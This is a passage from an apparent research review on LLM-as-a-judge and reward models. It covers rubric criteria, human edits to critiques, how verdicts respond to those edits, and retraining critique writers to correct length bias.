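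Telling a judge which criteria to use doesn't set how much weight it gives each one. Cao, Liu and colleagues gave judges the six most important attributes as criteria. Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels rose by three points, but the weights that best described its verdicts moved further from the target weights. With the same six attributes, reweighting was more accurate than the instruction for three of the four judges and essentially tied with it for the fourth.

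Well-chosen criteria can make a much larger difference. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, and in many of them the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. The judge's accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points when it used criteria written by people instead of its own. But each prompt had its own set of yes-or-no criteria, produced by two annotators and a senior reviewer. RLBFF's users can also write a principle for each prompt, which is practical for a few important cases but not for 100,000.

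Revising one general rubric takes less work. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a judge that assesses how an AI facilitates group discussions. After its developers rewrote the rubric to account for the state of the conversation, the judge's agreement with people rose from 0.29 to 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They measured this on only 50 decisions, and may have used the same decisions to guide the revision. The facilitator had learned from the original rubric to intervene after a fixed number of turns, a rule no annotator had endorsed.

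Critiques can help people find which sentence in a judge's criteria to rewrite. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a language model revises a judge's criteria after comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. When the judge and the humans both reject a text, the model also compares their reasons, which it couldn't do if the judge gave only a number. A right verdict with the wrong reason can therefore lead to a revision.

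### Editing a critique

Suppose a reward model prefers response A and writes in its critique that A is "thorough and covers every finding." A person can add to the critique that A breaks the word limit and misstates a figure, then have the model compute the verdict again. Whether the verdict changes depends on how much of the reward comes from the critique. If most of A's reward comes from the response itself, A can still win after the edit removes everything it gained from the critique.

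Nobody seems to have had people edit a trained reward model's critiques and then recomputed its verdicts. *Judging the Justification* comes close, with edits that add made-up evidence, remove important issues or add true but irrelevant details. But it uses these edits to test a model that scores rationales, and doesn't recompute the judge's verdict.

The closest experiment replaces a reward model's reasoning without rewriting any text. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), a generative reward model reasons in a compressed internal form instead of words. Across 398 pairs of responses, changing one criterion in the model's rubric shifted its preference by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds nearly a hundredfold. When the researchers restored the original rubric but kept the reasoning produced under the changed one, the preference still shifted in the direction of the changed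 criterion. This model's verdicts therefore depend on its reasoning, but a person can't read or edit that reasoning as text.

Other evidence suggests that a written correction often won't be enough to change a judgment. Somov and colleagues found that models frequently kept a decision after edits to the checklist that should have determined it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When a judge took one side despite mixed evidence, it had usually already listed the evidence against its ruling. Adding a missing fault to a critique might therefore leave the judgment unchanged.

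Fixing the fault that a model cites doesn't always change its judgment either. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decide whether patients qualify for a clinical trial. The researchers changed patients' records so that a model's stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. The most responsive model reversed its decision in only 65.0% of cases.

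### Why a scorer may mishandle an edited critique

A reward head like CLoud's is trained on critiques drawn from the model's own distribution, $p(c \mid x, y)$. A person's edit can produce a critique $c'$ that the model would almost never write, such as three warm sentences followed by a blunt correction. Such critiques are so rare in training that it does little to determine $r(x, y, c')$. After the edit, the reward might fall too much, too little or not at all. CLoud's loss of accuracy after training on critiques it did not write is a sign of this problem.

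Reasoning models have similar trouble with text they didn't write. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave 15 open models mathematics problems that all of them could normally solve, and inserted reasoning about an unrelated question into each model's work. On average, the models recovered and reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. The model that was best at ordinary mathematics recovered only 33.4% of the time, while one of the smallest recovered 98.4%.

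The models also struggled to use helpful text. Li and Goyal gave ten of them problems they almost never solved alone, along with the correct opening steps of a stronger model's solution. Even with these steps, no model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were hard for all ten. Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole reason, because student models did no better with steps from the model whose solutions they had trained on. Edits to critiques may work better, because judging two summaries is easier than solving these problems.

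Corrected scores can cause the same problem in a concept bottleneck model. If ArmoRM's predicted correctness scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.5, a person who entered a 1 would give the formula a value its weights were never fitted to. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a remedy from earlier work: making corrections during training and penalizing wrong answers both before and after each correction. A developer could train a reward head on edited critiques in the same way, with a label for how each edit should change the verdict. Unlike the effect of a corrected score in a fixed formula, which is known in advance, the effect of an edited critique has to be measured.

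### Retraining the critique writer

If instructions and edits fail, the developer can retrain the judge on pairs where the longer response is not the better one, or on human-written critiques that point out padding. Changing the model that writes the critiques also has a large effect on accuracy. Ye and colleagues trained reward models to read critiques from several other models. One built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model got 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning questions right without critiques, 43.1% with critiques from a small chat model and 69.9% with critiques from a much stronger one. Replacing a poor critic can therefore help, but the reward model has to be retrained on the new critiques.

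Retraining can change any of the model's judgments, including those that length never affected, and the developer can't calculate the changes in advance. The developer therefore has to repeat the padding test afterwards and include pairs where the longer answer is better, because retraining may overcorrect for length, as it seems to have done in several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.
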